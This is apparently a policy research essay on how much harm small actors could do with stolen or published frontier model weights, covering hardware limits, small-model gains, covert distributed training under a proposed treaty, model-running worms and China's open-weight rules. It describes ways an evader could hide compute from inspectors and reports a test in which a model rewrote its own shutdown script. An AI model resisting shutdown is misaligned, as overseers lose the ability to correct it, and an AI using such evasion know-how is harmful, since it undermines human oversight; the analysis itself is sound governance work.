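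A cluster that can hold a model in memory may not be able to run many copies of it quickly. The assumed model would leave only 280 gigabytes of the cluster's memory for the text its copies are working on. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek V3. If the assumed model also used 104 billion and the chips were otherwise as productive as DeepSeek's, 16 of them could run about 60 copies at 100 tokens per second. The real number would probably be much lower, because DeepSeek's rate comes from a system of more than a thousand chips that handled very large batches. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving Kimi K3 to customers, according to Thunder Compute, a company that sells access to chips. Scher and Thiergart thought governments might be able to control a diffuse leak above about that size.

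Sixty copies would still be a useful research group, but they would leave no chips in the cluster for experiments. If each task required a lot of reasoning, as in Ord's scenario, the cluster might do less than one copy's work.

### What ordinary computers can run

Far more people have a good laptop or gaming computer than have 16 H100s. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested how much such machines can do by giving about a million questions to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token. Half the questions were real messages to ChatGPT, and most of the others were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics. A small model succeeded on a chat message if another AI judged its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. On the other questions, it had to give the correct answer.

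The best small model of 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, succeeded on 71.3 percent of the questions while running on a chip for Apple's personal computers. The best one of 2023 succeeded on 23.2 percent. Users who always picked the right small model for each question would succeed on 88.7 percent, but nobody knows in advance which model will be right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also divided accuracy by the power the chip used, a measure they call intelligence per watt. It rose 5.3-fold in two years, 3.1-fold from better models and 1.7-fold from better chips.

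The questions in this test were much easier than AI research. Each needed only one reply, whereas a research project takes many steps and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. The best small model succeeded on 89 percent of the chat messages but only 65 percent of the reasoning problems. On reasoning problems in architecture and engineering, the small models together solved only 41 percent.

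Home computers are also inefficient. Running the same models, an Nvidia data center chip gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as an Apple chip. Handling 64 requests at once makes data centers another 11 to 20 times as efficient. If the two advantages multiply, a home user would need very roughly 20 to 45 times as much electricity as a data center for the same work.

Still, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers tune small models to particular tests more often than large ones.

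The lag is shorter for people with enough hardware to run the largest open-weight models. From January 2026 to the spring, those models were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's combined measure of ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, since developers can't train on tests they haven't seen. On PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI can improve another model through post-training, Kimi K3 scored 36.6, compared with 41.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 34.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

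Anyone with enough chips can already download and run a model that does some AI research nearly as well as the best models on sale last summer. Stealing a model that is on the market would therefore put a small actor less than a year ahead of what it could download. The gain would be larger if the developer had kept the model internal, or if companies stopped publishing weights.

### Why scattered machines don't add up

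A thousand hobbyists with one gaming card each have more computing power than a single criminal with 16 H100s. To run a large model together, they would have to split its weights between their homes. If each card had 32 gigabytes of memory, 32 cards could hold the assumed model at 4 bits, but the data for each token would have to pass through all 32 homes in turn. If each step over the internet took 20 milliseconds, a copy would generate about 1.5 tokens per second, compared with 20 or more for DeepSeek's users in 2025. The group could work on many texts at once, but each would progress this slowly.

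The hobbyists could instead each run a smaller model that fits on one card. The copies could divide up a research project, but they would be weaker researchers than a frontier model. They would also need to test their ideas by training models, and home internet connections are far too slow for the usual ways of training even a small model across several homes.

MIRI studied whether someone could get around that problem. The original draft already prohibited training over a network of small sites, but an evader could have hidden thousands of chips in sites below the limit and denied everything if inspectors found one. A MIRI researcher reviewed published experiments with this kind of training and built a simulator that extrapolates from them to larger networks than anyone has tried. In the simulation, the new memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model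 and force an evader to use five times as many sites, for a total of tens of thousands.

MIRI thinks an operation of that size would be very hard to keep secret under the chip tracking, informant rewards and inspections it recommends. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any of them could report it. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence of its connections to the others, even if the evader had tried to disguise the traffic. The simulation results come from the researcher's summary of a longer report and depend on how well the simulator extrapolates. But the cost alone would rule out hobbyists, since ten thousand sites at $100,000 each would cost $1 billion. The likely evader would be a state or a very rich company posing as many small owners.

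Running copies of a stolen model at hidden sites would leave fewer traces than training a model. The sites would not need to communicate with each other, so an inspector who found one might learn little about the rest. Chip tracking or leaks from technicians could still expose the operation.

Criminals don't always have to buy their hardware. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated self-spreading malware that ran open-weight models on the machines it had hijacked. These machines cost the criminal almost nothing, but most are much weaker than a gaming computer, and their owners can clean them or switch them off. Even if each had a GPU half as fast as an H100, a criminal would need half a million of them to match the 250,000 H100 equivalents at China's three largest sites.

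### How dangerous is a small actor?

In an online debate about protecting weights, one participant argued that a small actor who stole a model wouldn't be very dangerous, because using it for anything dangerous would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute, which is hard to buy in secret. The participant said they were quite confused about how much dangerous inference would cost.

The argument is sound for AI research. At the 2025 price, $300 million buys about 9,600 H100s, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data center with around 10,000. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would have about one six-hundredth the capacity of the 9,600.

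Misuse is different, because it may take very little computing. Another participant replied that a terrorist group or a weak state might need a powerful model only briefly, to help it make a weapon. Cyberattacks need more computing, since an attacker may want to try many targets, but even a few dozen copies could work on them day and night. The skeptic didn't dispute that such harm was possible, but thought it much less serious than human extinction. The skeptic also argued that if a leaked model on a few chips could take over the world, the same model would have done so years earlier on the largest clusters. That is a good reason to worry more about the largest clusters when the fear is an AI takeover, but it doesn't address smaller harms, such as criminals attacking a hospital's computers.

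The skeptic also doubted that theft between great powers was bad. Two countries might have equally good models while each thinks there is a 30 percent chance the other is far ahead. Both would then invest more to be safe, and each would respond to the other's investment. If they could examine each other's models, they might worry less. A country that expected rivals to copy its model at once would also gain less by rushing to build it. On this view, the best outcome might be for the major nations to have access to competing models.

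A critic answered that stealing a model is different from learning how many missiles a rival has, because the thief gets the model itself and can use it to help build a better one. The critic imagined a company that could reach superintelligence in eight months at full speed, with a model that already did most AI research. A rival with the same model and a fifth of the compute would need about 40 months. But neither side would know this for sure, and the company might fear that the rival could get there in five months. Without the stolen weights, the rival would first need at least a year to build a similar model, so the company could count on at least 17 months to make its systems safe or negotiate.

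The critic's case is stronger when the theft is secret, because secret theft reassures only the thief. The thief learns how good the victim's model is, but the victim doesn't learn how good the thief's is, or even that the thief has a copy. Letting both governments inspect each other's models might work better, but each would have to trust that the other was showing its best one.

The argument from stability doesn't apply to small actors, whatever its merits for great powers. Washington can threaten China's data centers, lift its own cap or offer concessions in a treaty. A criminal group has no data centers to threaten and no reason to negotiate, and it may be impossible to identify. The sanctions in MIRI's draft also only work against governments that care about them. If thousands of people have the weights, the harm depends largely on the most reckless of them.

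*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argued that controls on large clusters depend on dangerous models staying big and expensive. Kembery expected small models, openly published models, and training spread over many sites to escape those controls. He thought frontier models might speed this up by finding more efficient algorithms, but that the timing was unclear and progress might stall. Events since then have partly supported his forecast. Saad-Falcon and colleagues documented rapid gains in small models, but the best open-weight models have grown too large for home computers and, in the case of Kimi K3, for an unregistered cluster.

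### If a state publishes what it stole

Small actors are unlikely to steal a well-protected model themselves, but they could get one if a state stole it and published the weights, or if one of the many engineers adapting it to new chips leaked a copy. Thousands of people would then have a model that had been held in a few data centers under one government.

China is the obvious case, because its companies publish the weights of some of their best models and its government has encouraged them to. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain why this suits Beijing in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Developers around the world improve the models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Government and military users can also run the models offline on secret data. But Cheung and Wang point out that once people have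 modified published weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can track them.

Chinese scholars have therefore proposed sorting models into tiers. Under a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May 2026, companies would only have to register basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and companies would generally not publish technology central to national security. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving toward something like this. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thought in August that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. Webster noted that Xi Jinping had called in a single speech for encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable.

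In October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to the list of controlled exports. Companies would have to register before exporting any of them, and the ministries took comments until November 15. An account affiliated with state television said China would ban exports of models trained on the country's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could release models openly.

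The draft treats a model's weights differently from access to the model. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported, while Beijing would oversee transfers of the technology itself. The ministries also want to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding security flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at about the same time. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is letting open models flow while making clear that it can stop them.

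Companies are also setting their own limits. On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy with safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model approved for DeepSeek's online service will need separate approval before anyone can download it. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models.

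A practical reason for separate approvals is that people who download a model can run it without the developer's filters. About a week before the policy appeared, the research group Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without such filters and 12 percent of tests with them.

If Beijing adopts rules like Chen's, a stolen American frontier model would almost certainly belong in the top tier, and Beijing would have further reasons to keep it secret. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft, end China's advantage over countries without the model, and make the model available to criminals inside China. The tiers would therefore tend to keep the stolen weights in a few hands. Cheung and Wang report that officials have discussed treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as an offense under the National Security Law,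 which would discourage engineers from passing on the weights.

These rules would bind companies more than the government that wrote them. In a crisis, Beijing might publish the model to ruin an American company's business or to make an American cap pointless. It seems more likely that the government would give the stolen model to a Chinese company, which would use it to train its own models and publish one. The published model would have only some of the original's abilities, and regulators would have little reason to ask where it got them.

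A senior engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing even China's most advanced weights changes little, because most people lack the compute to use them on a threatening scale and the United States has stronger models anyway. Zhipu itself publishes weights, but memory requirements support the engineer's point about compute. If a state published a 10-terabyte model, running it on H100s would take 125 of them, nearly eight times MIRI's limit. Under the treaty, only registered clusters could run it at full size, and inspectors could see them.

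That protection would weaken as people used the published model to train smaller ones. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 suggests that a few billion tokens of the published model's answers might be enough to train one, and a registered company or a state outside the treaty could produce them in hours. The smaller models would be worse at research but could run on a single gaming card, which the treaty's inspectors would not check.
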